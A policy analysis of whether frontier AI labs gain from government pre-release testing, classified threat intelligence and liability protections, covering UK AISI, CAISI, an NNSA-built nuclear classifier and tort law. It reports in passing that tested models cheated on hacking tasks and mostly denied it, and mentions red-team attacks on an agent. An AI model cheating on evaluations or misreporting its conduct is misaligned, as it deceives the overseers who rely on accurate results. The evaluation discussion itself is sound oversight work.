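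Tests across several labs can also reveal problems with the tests themselves. According to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026), UK AISI reported in July 2026 that all five frontier models it had checked for cheating on hacking tasks did cheat, and that most would not admit it when asked. A lab that learns this has reason to recheck its own scores, since a model that cheats may appear more skilled than it is. It also learns that its rivals' models cheat, so a mistake unique to its own training is a less likely cause.

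### Could a lab get the same findings elsewhere?

Labs already have many testers besides government evaluators. OpenAI says it put its biological safeguards through more than 5,000 hours of testing in three campaigns, and it also worked with other outside partners. Anthropic runs bug bounties, which pay members of the public for reporting flaws. It argues that bounties produce many varied reports, while specialist teams are better at finding subtle flaws that take deep technical knowledge to spot.

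Private companies can hire specialists too, and Irregular already tests models' hacking skills. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent required experts in conventional security and AI to work together, which is unusual, though a company could also assemble such a team. Some knowledge of biological weapons and hostile states is harder for companies to obtain, particularly if it is classified. In their accounts, neither lab identifies a flaw that testers found only because they knew a government secret.

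Trust may be a bigger advantage. In 2025, most outside evaluators had only an ordinary user's access, while UK AISI could read the reasoning of OpenAI's monitors and Anthropic's list of known weaknesses. The government teams may have found more partly because they had more access. To tell how much was due to skill rather than access, a lab would have to give a private team the same access for the same time and compare the results. Neither lab reported doing so.

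A lab would find it harder to produce the comparison with rival models itself. It can test competitors' public products, but it can't normally get their unreleased models or versions with the safeguards removed. An evaluator that works with several labs can get these, and it can apply the same test to each model, which is how UK AISI could place Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 on one scale. However, a lab benefits only if the evaluator shares or publishes the comparison, and a lab with a weak model might prefer that it did neither.

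Labs have released models without UK AISI's findings when they had reason to. In September 2026 Anthropic kept Claude Mythos 5.1 out of UK AISI's pre-release testing. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out that later tests can still uncover problems, but they come too late for the lab to change its safeguards before launch. Later that month Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) says the White House had reportedly asked both companies to withhold the new models from UK AISI until American officials had tested them.

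The episode suggests that the labs didn't consider British testing essential, since they could have delayed the launches until UK AISI had tested the models. It doesn't show that they thought the testing was worthless, because the request came from their own government.

### Budgets and staff

The value of a test depends partly on what the evaluator can afford, and UK AISI is much better funded than CAISI. UK AISI has £66 million a year, 100 or more technical staff, and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing facilities. Its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute in October 2026. The announcement doesn't give a period for the money, but spread over three years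 it would raise the annual budget by about 60%.

CAISI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth as much as UK AISI, ABC News reported in November 2026. The money was its share of the $55 million Congress gave NIST for AI research and measurement in fiscal 2026, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026), in which members of Congress asked for NIST's AI work to be fully funded. In June, *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), from NIST's budget office, put CAISI's current funding at $11 million and described a request for $28 million in fiscal 2027, which began in October. Even $28 million would be only about a third of UK AISI's present budget.

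According to its jobs page at NIST, CAISI has small teams and hires only US citizens. The citizenship rule excludes many of the foreign researchers who work in American AI. CAISI's leadership has also been unstable. The Commerce Department hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST now runs CAISI as well. A lab that wants months of repeated testing needs an evaluator whose staff stay long enough to learn the lab's systems.

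The difference in funding shows most in work that takes time or computing power. UK AISI can build its own simulated networks and pay for ten long attempts by each of several models, while CAISI has to be more selective. But in the case of ChatGPT Agent, a small team with the right mix of skills found an attack that a far richer company had missed, so an evaluator's budget is only a rough guide to what a lab will learn.

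Both the White House and industry have said they want CAISI to have more money. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress in January that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* calls for a stronger CAISI and for the federal government to lead the testing of the most advanced models. OpenAI may well value CAISI's findings, but it has another motive, since the single national safety regime that the document favours could spare the company from following different rules in different states.

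### The reputational value of being tested

A government test can help a lab win trust even if the lab learns nothing new from it. When OpenAI first agreed to share models with the American institute, Schwartz commented in *Will OpenAI sharing future AI models early with the government* that a government "stamp of approval" would help the company win trust and that it wouldn't want competitors to get one first. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* names UK AISI and CAISI, along with METR, among the independent organisations that have tested its models. OpenAI also says that outside experts' analyses build "accountability and trust" in its systems.

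Independent test results are most useful to a lab when people doubt its own claims. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview so dangerous that it launched an initiative worth over $100 million to secure critical software. Sceptics accused the company of exaggerating, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). UK AISI's tests supported Anthropic's claim that the model was a real advance. But they also supported the sceptics, some of whom had pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several hacking benchmarks. In UK AISI's tests, GPT-5.5 did as well on "The Last Ones" as the first version of Mythos Preview.

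Evidence that a model is dangerous can help a lab sell it. A score that worries a security official may impress a customer who wants the most capable model for defending a network or writing software. A finding of broken safeguards has no such benefit, so the "damage from bad findings" in the participation condition is smaller for results about abilities than for results about safeguards.

Testing does not amount to approval. UK AISI doesn't certify models as safe, and NIST's consortium template rules out endorsing members' products. A test also covers only the dangers that the evaluator looks for. In a parliamentary exchange published in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, the MP Anneliese Dodds said that UK AISI's pre-release analysis had not prevented Grok, xAI's chatbot, from producing more than 3 million sexualised images. UK AISI's published examples of its research include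 hacking, loss of human control and manipulation, but not abusive images. Even if UK AISI tested that version of Grok, good results on those subjects would not have shown whether it would produce such images.

If a lab announces only that a government has tested its model, readers can't tell whether the model did well or badly, or whether the testing took three days or three months. The lab gets much the same credit regardless, unless someone publishes the results.

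## What can classified testing and threat intelligence add?

Classified testing can show a lab whether its model reveals secrets that most of the lab's staff cannot legally know. Threat intelligence, information about who is planning an attack and how, can warn a lab that someone is trying to steal or copy its model. The best-documented benefit so far is a filter for conversations about nuclear weapons, which Anthropic built with the US government and described in 2025. The Trump administration promised labs much more in June 2026, but it has published little about what they have received. An older American programme for sharing warnings with companies lost about two thirds of its participants between 2020 and 2024.

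### What only a state knows

Much of what makes a nuclear weapon work is secret by law in the United States. A lab can hire physicists, but they can't compare a model's answers with real weapon designs unless the government has cleared them to see secrets, which requires a background check. Even a cleared physicist could not tell uncleared colleagues which answers were right, because confirming a correct answer may reveal the secret. A lab working alone has to judge its model against public textbooks, and could fail to notice an answer that supplies information they leave out.

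Governments also learn about hostile groups from informants and intercepted messages. A lab sees what its users type, but often doesn't know who they are or what else they are doing. An intelligence agency might know that a group is struggling with a particular step in making a weapon, and testers would then know which questions matter most.

Some of this intelligence may concern the labs themselves. An agency that has penetrated a foreign hacking unit might learn that the unit plans to steal a particular lab's model weights through a particular supplier. The lab's security staff would normally see such an attack only when it reached their systems.

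### From a secret test to a usable filter

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for America's nuclear weapons, began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. NNSA staff wrote the questions, so the testers already knew the secrets they were protecting. They tested whether people could misuse the model to develop weapons, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

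The model ran on computers approved for top secret information. Anthropic believed that no frontier model had done so before. Testers can't safely type some questions into an ordinary chatbot, because a precise question can itself reveal a secret. The pilot was due to continue until February 2025 and later included Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

After a year of testing, the NNSA wrote Anthropic a list of risk indicators, which are signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about nuclear weapons from a harmless one about energy, medicine or policy. It prepared the list at a classification level that Anthropic's team could read, so the engineers could learn what to look for without seeing the secret weapons knowledge behind each sign.

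Anthropic's staff turned the list into a classifier. Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations and the NNSA had to keep some information classified, so they tested the classifier on artificial conversations. Anthropic used example prompts from the NNSA to generate hundreds more, some worrying and some harmless. It ran these through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked the labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

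In preliminary tests, Anthropic reported, the classifier caught 94.8% of the queries about nuclear weapons and raised no false alarms. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. These figures also show roughly what was in the test. If *h* is the share of prompts that were about weapons, then

> 0.948 × *h* + 1 × (1 − *h*) = 0.962

which makes *h* about 0.73. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* put the number of prompts at more than 300. With 300 prompts, about 220 would have been about weapons and 80 harmless, and the classifier would have missed about 11 of the 220.

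Eighty harmless prompts are too few to show that false alarms are very rare. Even if the classifier wrongly flagged 3% of harmless conversations, it would have about a 9% chance of getting through all 80 without a mistake. A small error rate matters a great deal in real use because almost everyone who asks about nuclear topics has an innocent reason. If 10 of every 10,000 such conversations were dangerous, a classifier with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag about 100 innocent conversations along with nine or ten dangerous ones.

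The classifier did raise false alarms when Anthropic began using it on a portion of Claude's traffic. When nuclear weapons in the Middle East were in the news, it flagged people who were only discussing current events. A second system, which summarises many flagged conversations together, correctly classed these as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who were sending deliberately worrying prompts and didn't know it was running. That is a better test than one with artificial prompts, although Anthropic did not say how many testers the classifier caught or whether it caught any real attempt to get help with a weapon.

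The project shows that a government can turn secret knowledge into a working safeguard, but Anthropic did not compare the classifier with one built from public information alone, so it is unclear how much the secret knowledge helped. The project is even weaker evidence for early access, because Claude 3 Sonnet was already public when the tests began and a classifier of this kind can protect later models too. Anthropic also said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for the leading labs, so that others could build similar safeguards with the NNSA. A lab might therefore benefit without having taken part in the original tests.

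### TRAINS and the secret benchmark

The NNSA knows about nuclear weapons, but a frontier model could also help with hacking or biological weapons, which are other agencies' responsibility. CAISI draws on those agencies' experts through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce.

For a lab, the attraction is access to these specialists through its agreement with CAISI. But NIST doesn't make clear whether the taskforce's feedback goes to the labs or only to CAISI. It also gives no example of a flaw that a TRAINS expert found, so the taskforce has much less public evidence behind it than the nuclear classifier does.

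Under Executive Order 14409, as published in the Federal Register, several departments develop a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests that measures hacking ability. The NSA's director decides which models are covered after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The departments had until 1 August 2026 to set this up, but by 25 June, when the government began clearing trusted partners, it was already treating at least one model as covered.

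Keeping the tasks secret helps prevent a model from scoring well from memory, which can happen when a public test's questions and answers end up in its training data. A secret benchmark can also use real attack methods that a government would never publish, so a lab could learn things from it that public tests would miss.

But a score is hard to act on if the lab can't see the tasks. The lab would not know whether its model had broken into a realistic network or only solved a set of puzzles, or whether a fault in the test had spoiled the result. Even if the NSA explained the details to a few cleared employees, those employees could not repeat them to the engineers who would have to make changes. The NNSA solved this problem with its list of indicators, but the order has no equivalent.

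Outsiders can check even less. When UK AISI published its results for Mythos Preview, readers could see the number of attempts and that there were no human defenders, and judge the result accordingly. With a secret benchmark, the public has to trust the agency that ran it. A lab could say the government had found its model safe, or a government could say a rival's model was dangerous, and nobody without a security clearance could examine the evidence.

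### Warnings of theft, copying and misuse

Three days after the order, President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave the defence and energy departments, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA's AI Security Center 120 days, until 3 October, to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies". The aim is to help secure the most advanced American AI technology. The partnerships "may include":

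- sharing threat intelligence
- joint exercises in attacking AI systems
- help with vetting employees
- joint security research that companies can't do alone
- better physical and computer security for data centres
- technical support like that given to defence contractors

Warnings of theft are perhaps the most valuable item for a lab. A useful warning includes something the lab can search for, such as the internet addresses an attacker uses or the fingerprint of a malicious file. Before sharing it, the agency removes anything that would reveal how it got the information. The lab can then search its records for these signs, close off the attacker's route and tell the agency what it found. If the agency removes too much, the lab gets only a general warning that foreign spies are interested in AI, which it already knew.

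Vetting employees also helps protect against theft. A dishonest engineer may be more dangerous than an outside hacker, because the engineer already has access to the lab's systems. A lab can check a job applicant's references and criminal record, but it can't search intelligence files for links to a foreign spy service.

The memorandum mentions "malicious distillation attacks", in which someone copies a model by training another on its answers. A lab can look for accounts that send suspiciously large numbers of similar queries, but this is harder if the copier spreads the queries across thousands of accounts under different names. An intelligence agency may know which companies are fronts for the same customer. With that information, the lab could connect the accounts.

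When someone misuses a model, more of the useful information starts at the lab. The lab has the prompts that a criminal or foreign agent typed, and the government may know who that person is. Each side could help the other, but the lab might easily send many reports and hear nothing back, because an agency that opens an investigation has good reason to keep it quiet.

All of this is optional for the government, because the list begins with "may include". The memorandum creates no enforceable rights and doesn't require agencies to publish what they share. It required a classified annex within 90 days, which may contain further terms. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could oversee the partnerships. Such oversight might be the only way for outsiders to learn whether labs have received anything useful.

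The memorandum also doesn't make a lab's help with testing a condition of receiving intelligence, so under its terms a lab could refuse early access and still join a partnership. The government has its own reason to warn such a lab, because a foreign rival that stole an American model would gain whether or not CAISI had tested it. Threatening to withhold warnings would therefore give the government little leverage. In practice, though, people who work together on tests may find it easier to pass on a warning, and a lab with cleared staff and secure rooms can be told more.

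A lab's wider relations with the government could matter more. Under the memorandum, agencies must end national-security contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. One policy is that no company should be able to disable or degrade an AI system the military depends on. Agencies may grant waivers of up to a year, and the memorandum mentions testing arrangements and threat-intelligence sharing as possible grounds. So an agency could keep exchanging intelligence with a lab that is out of political favour, but if that work depended on a contract, someone might have to justify it every year.

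### The clearinghouse for software flaws

The June order also created GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software flaws. As AI models get better at finding flaws, they may produce reports faster than people can check and fix them, and the clearinghouse is meant to handle those reports. The Treasury houses it, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

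The law firm Wiley Rein explains the process in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026). An organisation that has found flaws with AI can report them to the GOLD EAGLE clearinghouse, which checks that they are real and removes duplicates. GOLD EAGLE then ranks the flaws by urgency and passes them to the software's makers through VINCE, a reporting platform run by Carnegie Mellon University. The makers write patches, which GOLD EAGLE helps distribute to the government departments, utilities and other organisations that need them. Companies still report ordinary flaws directly through VINCE and attacks in progress through separate channels.

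If a lab's model finds thousands of flaws in other companies' products, the clearinghouse can take over much of the work of sorting and reporting them. It also coordinates scanning so that two labs don't spend money searching the same software. Labs use the same operating systems and open-source code as everyone else, so faster patches would make their own systems harder to break into. But every user of the software gets that benefit, including labs that contribute nothing. The clearinghouse doesn't deal with jailbreaks or warn labs about spies.

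In July 2026 the White House (2026) announced that GOLD EAGLE had begun to take in and prioritise flaws from several industries, but it did not say how many flaws had been received, how many patches had been delivered or which companies were taking part. Geller (2026) reported in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that experts thought the government's promises were overblown, although they said the programme could help organisations decide what to fix first. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. An announcement from a programme's first weeks can't show whether it works, but the government could easily publish a count of patches without revealing secrets.

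The terms for joining are also unclear, since Protect Democracy's request for them failed. The order does not make early access to a model a condition of joining.

### What happened when companies shared warnings before

The United States has spent a decade trying to get companies and the government to warn each other about hackers. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 set up a voluntary system for this and gave legal protection to those who use it. The system covers *cyber threat indicators*, such as technical signs of an attack or a security weakness, and *defensive measures*, or ways to detect, prevent or reduce a threat.

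A company that shares these in the way the Act requires gets several protections. The Act limits the company's liability for sharing and protects competitors from antitrust law when they exchange warnings. The public can't obtain the shared material through freedom-of-information requests, as Inside Privacy explains, and sharing it doesn't waive the company's legal privilege, such as the right to keep its lawyers' advice confidential. The Act also limits how regulators can use the material, according to the law firm Hunton. These protections address some of a lab's main worries about reporting an attack to the government.

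The Act would cover some of a lab's reports more clearly than others. An attempt to break into a lab's servers and steal its weights is an ordinary cyber threat, and the technical signs of it should qualify. Bulk copying through normal customer accounts is less clear, because the copier may not break into anything. A user's questions about nuclear weapons probably would not qualify, since they don't threaten a computer system. The Act also doesn't obviously cover a lab that hands over a whole model for testing. Wiley Rein advises companies to ask their lawyers if they are unsure whether the Act covers what they send to GOLD EAGLE, and suggests that contracts might fill any gap.

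The protections may not last long either, so a lab planning years of cooperation can't rely on them. The Act expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress revived it with short extensions, first to January 2026 and then to September. A stopgap measure keeps it in force until 11 December 2026, according to DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026). Banks, utilities and other industries want it extended to 2035. In October, long-term renewal was stuck in the Senate because Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insisted on adding a provision about speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

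The Act's main practical result was Automated Indicator Sharing, a free system that CISA launched in 2016. It lets computers exchange threat indicators in real time, so that one organisation's discovery can quickly protect the others. In September 2024 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported that between 2020 and 2022 participation had fallen from 304 organisations to 135, and the number of indicators shared had fallen by 93%. The inspector general's follow-up report, *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), extends the figures to 2024.

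| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10.3 million |

The legal protections were in force throughout these years, so they were not enough to keep organisations in the system. The inspector general partly blamed CISA, which had no strategy for recruiting participants and paused efforts to promote the system in May 2022. At least one major organisation didn't know the system existed, according to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report*.

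The number of shared indicators collapsed for a different reason. One federal agency that had supplied about 9 million of them stopped because of unspecified security concerns about moving information into the system. The recovery in 2024 was just as fragile because it came mainly from one cybersecurity company, which supplied 89% of the indicators in the collection open to all participants. DHS OIG warned that the system depended too much on single contributors.

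A high count of indicators doesn't prove that they were useful. *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing*, a 2022 audit by the DHS inspector general, found that CISA met the Act's basic requirements but had made limited progress in improving the quality of the information. The GAO, Congress's auditor, likewise reported in 2023 that all seven agencies involved had written the policies the Act required, but having those policies doesn't ensure that the information agencies send helps companies.

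The private participants who spoke to the inspector general for the 2025 report called the system useful and effective. But only 10 of the 135 organisations approached gave any feedback, and satisfied ones may have been more willing to reply. The system costs about $1 million a month to run, which is more than CAISI's entire budget.

Sharing with AI labs could go better, because there are only a few of them and officials can call each one. A lab also doesn't need millions of indicators, and one accurate warning about a planned theft would be worth more. However, the small number of labs makes dependence on a single source worse. If the NSA supplied nearly all the intelligence and then stopped, as the unnamed agency did in 2022, a lab would have no replacement and might never learn why.

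Companies can also give more than they get. The Record reported that members of another CISA partnership with industry complained to Politico in 2024 that it was slow to act on their tips and lacked technical experts. CISA may now have less influence over AI as well. It was absent from the government's newest AI security project in October 2026, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026).

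Security clearances limit what an agency can tell a lab, even when the agency is willing to share. The DHS inspector general counted 1,991 people in the private sector with active clearances through CISA in 2024, across all the industries CISA works with. CISA granted 396 of these that year. A lab whose security team has no cleared members must wait for an agency to write an unclassified version of a warning, and an attack may happen before that version is ready.

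### What the agencies want for themselves

Intelligence agencies also want to use the models they test. Under NSPM-11, national security agencies are to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals without delay" and close the gap between what the public can use and what their own staff can use. Government Executive (2026) reported that the memorandum calls for agencies such as the FBI to build close relationships with AI companies to get new models faster.

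The NSA has a conflict of interest when it tests a model's hacking ability. The agency defends American networks but breaks into foreign ones, and a model that finds unknown flaws is useful for both. A tester focused on defence would want the lab to limit that ability or restrict who can use it, while a colleague who collects intelligence might prefer to keep it, at least in the government's version. If a test reveals a flaw in widely used software, the agency also has to choose between telling the software's maker and keeping the flaw secret for its own operations.

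The same experience makes the NSA a good judge of a model. People who break into well-defended networks for a living can tell whether a model's attack would work outside a laboratory. UK AISI's published tests could not settle that question for Mythos Preview. The NSA also has a strong reason to stop other countries from getting the same tool. A lab may therefore value the NSA's opinion but worry about what else the agency will do with its model.

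The framework must limit government use, which partly addresses this worry, but outsiders can't tell whether those limits keep a model given for testing out of intelligence operations. Access logs would help a lab enforce such a limit only if the lab could read them.

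## Can taking part protect a lab from liability?

Letting a government test a model gives a lab no known protection against lawsuits from people the model later harms. The published agreements include none, and the newest bills in Congress would do more to increase labs' liability than to limit it. Testing still affects a lab's position in court, because it leaves a dated record of what the lab knew about its model before release.

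### What the existing agreements offer

Britain's three memoranda contain no promises about claims by injured people. Nor do NIST's announcements of the American testing agreements, although the agreements' unpublished texts might. The protections in Executive Order 14409 cover a lab's secrets, so they wouldn't help if criminals used the lab's model to shut down a hospital's computers and the hospital sued.

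A contract could not do much more, because two parties can't sign away a third party's rights. The hospital never agreed to the deal between the lab and the government, so it can still sue unless a legislature or a court limits its rights. The government could offer the lab an indemnity by contract, which is a promise to cover the lab's losses if someone else sues.

Under NIST's 2023 consortium template, the company indemnifies the government. Clauses of this kind typically require the company to pay if an outsider sues the government over what the company did with the joint research. CAISI's testing agreements may divide losses differently, but the template gives labs no reason to expect NIST to pay their damages.

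A federal agency would also struggle to reverse the clause and promise to pay a lab's damages. The Antideficiency Act stops officials from committing money that Congress has not provided, and an open-ended promise would commit such money. Congress has allowed exceptions, for instance for defence contractors whose work is unusually hazardous. CAISI would need a similar exception before it could make that promise to a lab.

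### How a test report looks in court

Many claims would rest on negligence, which requires the injured person to show that the lab failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. In its defense, a lab could use the record of a government test to show that it gave the testers deep access, fixed the problems they found and let them test again. For example, OpenAI's months of work with UK AISI on biological safeguards could help its defense.

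A record of taking part in government evaluations would help a lab but might not be enough. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios, even though most tug owners did not supply them. By the same reasoning, a lab could take every test that its rivals take and still be negligent.

A test that finds a serious flaw can also help the person suing. In *Grimshaw v. Ford* (1981), a driver and passenger had been burned when another car hit their Ford Pinto from behind. Ford's own crash tests helped prove that the company had known the fuel tank was vulnerable. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million.

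Whether a report helps or hurts a lab in court depends largely on what the lab does between receiving it and releasing the model. OpenAI fixed the flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent within one business day, so CAISI's report would mostly help OpenAI. A lab that received the same report and launched its product unchanged would look more like Ford. A report that arrives three days before launch is especially awkward, because the lab knows about the flaws but has hardly any time to fix them.

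A confidentiality promise doesn't remove this danger. It binds the officials who hold the report, but a court can still order the lab to hand over its own copy. Legal privilege may protect an investigation run by the lab's lawyers, but most American courts have held that a company loses the privilege when it shares the material with the government. A federal rule of evidence stops claimants from using a repair as proof of fault, but only if the company made the repair after the injury, so the rule doesn't cover repairs made before release.

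The government can keep classified results out of court, even when one side needs them to make its case. A lab that does very well on the NSA's secret benchmark might therefore be unable to tell a jury.

Testing can hurt a lab under product liability law, where a claimant has to prove a defect but may not have to prove carelessness. Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 gives producers a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. A lab could not use that defence if UK AISI had described the defect in a report before release. It is uncertain whether the Act covers software supplied online. The European Union's revised directive explicitly covers such software if it is put on the market after 9 December 2026, and an agreement with the British or American government would not protect a lab from it.

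A model bill for US states from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety, would treat frontier models as products and make the adequacy of pre-release testing one factor in deciding whether a model is defective. Under that rule, turning testers away could count against a lab in court.

Another model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would impose strict liability, under which the lab pays for the harm however careful it was. A good test report would be no defence, although the lab would still gain from finding and fixing flaws. The bill would also void contracts that force others to indemnify a frontier developer, so a lab couldn't make its customers cover the cost.

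*Catastrophic Liability* (2025), a paper that draws on nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity, argues that secrecy about AI development leaves everyone worse off. This is plausible for a careful lab, which needs records to prove its care, but less convincing for a lab that expects bad results and doubts it could fix the problems in time. Such a lab may prefer to have no report, unless courts or legislatures penalize it for not having one.

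### Shields from other industries

American law sometimes limits a company's liability when the government has been closely involved with its product. In each such case, the company has to give the government much more than a few weeks of voluntary access.

The government contractor defence comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A Marine helicopter crashed into the sea off Virginia, and its co-pilot, David Boyle, drowned. His father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. The Supreme Court ruled that the maker of military equipment is not liable under state law for a design defect if three conditions hold:

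- the government approved reasonably precise specifications
- the equipment matched those specifications
- the supplier warned the government about dangers that the supplier knew of and the government did not

The court reasoned that officials had to be free to weigh safety against military needs when choosing a design, without a jury overruling them through a lawsuit against the supplier. The defence requires suppliers to warn of dangers because it would otherwise reward them for keeping quiet.

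A lab that lets CAISI test its model would fail the first condition, because the lab designed the model for its own customers and CAISI neither wrote nor approved the specifications. A lab would have a better argument if it built a version for the Pentagon to a detailed government design.

Federal approval can also block claims under state law, an effect lawyers call pre-emption. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter burst inside a patient during heart treatment. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the catheter, and a federal statute barred states from adding their own safety requirements for medical devices. The Supreme Court held that a duty enforced through a negligence suit counts as such a requirement, so the patient's claims failed.

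To get that protection, a device had to pass a demanding review. The court noted that the FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours on each application for full approval, and that the maker needed permission to change the design in ways that affected safety. Many devices instead reached the market by a shorter route, in which the maker showed that the device resembled an existing one and the FDA spent about 20 hours on it. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the court had let injured patients sue over a device that took the shorter route.

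Even full regulatory approval doesn't always protect a product's maker from liability. Diana Levine lost part of her arm after a clinician injected Wyeth's anti-nausea drug in a risky way. The FDA had approved the drug's label, but in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) the Supreme Court upheld her damages award against the company. Congress had not expressly barred injury lawsuits over prescription drugs, and Wyeth could have strengthened its warning without waiting for FDA approval.

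*Wyeth* fits AI better than *Riegel*. CAISI does not approve models, no federal statute bars injury claims against labs, and a lab can add a safeguard or warning at any time. To get Medtronic's protection, labs would need Congress to create a real approval system with a pre-emption clause. They would probably also need permission to change approved models, which would be a large sacrifice for companies that constantly update their products.

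The SAFETY Act of 2002 is closer to a bargain that a lab might accept. After the attacks of September 2001, companies feared that lawsuits would ruin them if their security products failed to stop a terrorist. The Act lets a company ask the Department of Homeland Security to review an anti-terrorism product. If the department designates the product, the Act limits the company's liability for an act of terrorism to an amount of insurance that the department sets, and bars punitive damages. If the department also certifies the product, courts presume that the government contractor defence applies unless a claimant proves fraud or wilful misconduct in the company's application.

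In return, the company must show that the product works, give the department its safety analyses and buy the insurance. The protection covers only acts of terrorism, as the department defines them. Anthropic's classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons might qualify as an anti-terrorism product, but a general chatbot would be less likely to. Neither product would be protected if someone used the model for ordinary fraud.

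The Act's protection is largely untested. After a gunman fired on a concert crowd from an MGM hotel in Las Vegas in 2017, MGM argued that the Act protected it because the concert's security contractor held a certification. MGM later agreed to settle for up to $800 million, so the courts never decided whether the Act protected it.

Aviation offers protection in exchange for information. In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an instruction to approach the airport. Another airline's crew had narrowly avoided the same accident weeks earlier, but their warning had not reached other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots and others send reports to NASA, which removes the names before sharing the lessons.

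A pilot who reports a mistake to NASA within ten days can avoid a fine or a suspended licence, even if the FAA finds that the pilot broke a rule. The mistake must have been unintentional, and the pilot must have had no violation in the previous five years. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents. Having NASA receive the reports also matters, because pilots would be less willing to confess to the FAA, which can punish them.

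A reporting program for AI labs could waive regulatory penalties for a lab that promptly reported a jailbreak or a model that escaped its test environment. The public would lose little, because injured people could still sue. But the waiver would not help a lab whose evaluator has no power to impose penalties.

### What a cap does to a lab's incentives

The danger of shielding labs from lawsuits is that they may take less care. Suppose that a model has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of harm, and that a precaution costing $40 million would halve that chance. If the lab must pay for all the harm, the precaution saves it

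> (1% − 0.5%) × $10 billion = $50 million

in expected liability, so it is worth buying. If the law caps the lab's liability at $2 billion, the same precaution saves only 0.5% of $2 billion, or $10 million. The lab is then better off without it, although the precaution still prevents $50 million of expected harm.

A cap that applies only if the lab takes the precaution restores the incentive to take it. The table shows the cost of the precaution plus the expected damages under each rule.

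| Rule | Lab's cost with the precaution | Lab's cost without it | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full liability | $90 million | $100 million | Take the precaution |
| $2 billion cap for every lab | $50 million | $20 million | Skip it |
| $2 billion cap only for labs that take the precaution | $50 million | $100 million | Take the precaution |

The drawback of the conditional cap is that if the disaster happens anyway, the victims lose $10 billion and recover at most $2 billion from the lab. The victims, their insurers or taxpayers have to bear the other $8 billion.

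The cap also gives the lab a reason to meet the condition whether or not doing so reduces risk. Suppose the condition were a certificate that did nothing for safety. Getting it would still cut the lab's expected liability from $100 million to $20 million, so the lab would pay up to $80 million for it. The choice of condition therefore matters more than the size of the cap.

For the same reason, early access alone would be a poor condition. Suppose a lab earns the cap simply by letting CAISI test its model, and the test shows the need for the $40 million precaution. The lab already has its cap, so it saves money by ignoring the advice, as in the second row of the table. A safe harbour would have to depend on fixing serious flaws, and probably on a second test to check the repairs.

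Real labs can't know these probabilities so precisely, and they have other reasons to avoid a disaster, such as protecting their reputations. Some victims would struggle to prove that the model caused their loss, which weakens the incentive even without a cap. A company that can't pay $10 billion already has a cap, because nobody can collect more than it owns. The law can partly correct for that by requiring insurance, as the SAFETY Act does.

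### The AI proposals

Two bills from 2025 would have given developers new protection from liability. California's SB 813, in its 2025 form, would have given developers a defence against claims for injury and property damage if a private verifier of their choice had certified the model. The federal RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, dealt with AI that doctors, lawyers and other professionals use to serve their clients. It would have protected developers from lawsuits over the AI's errors if they published information about the model's design and limits, except in cases of recklessness or fraud.

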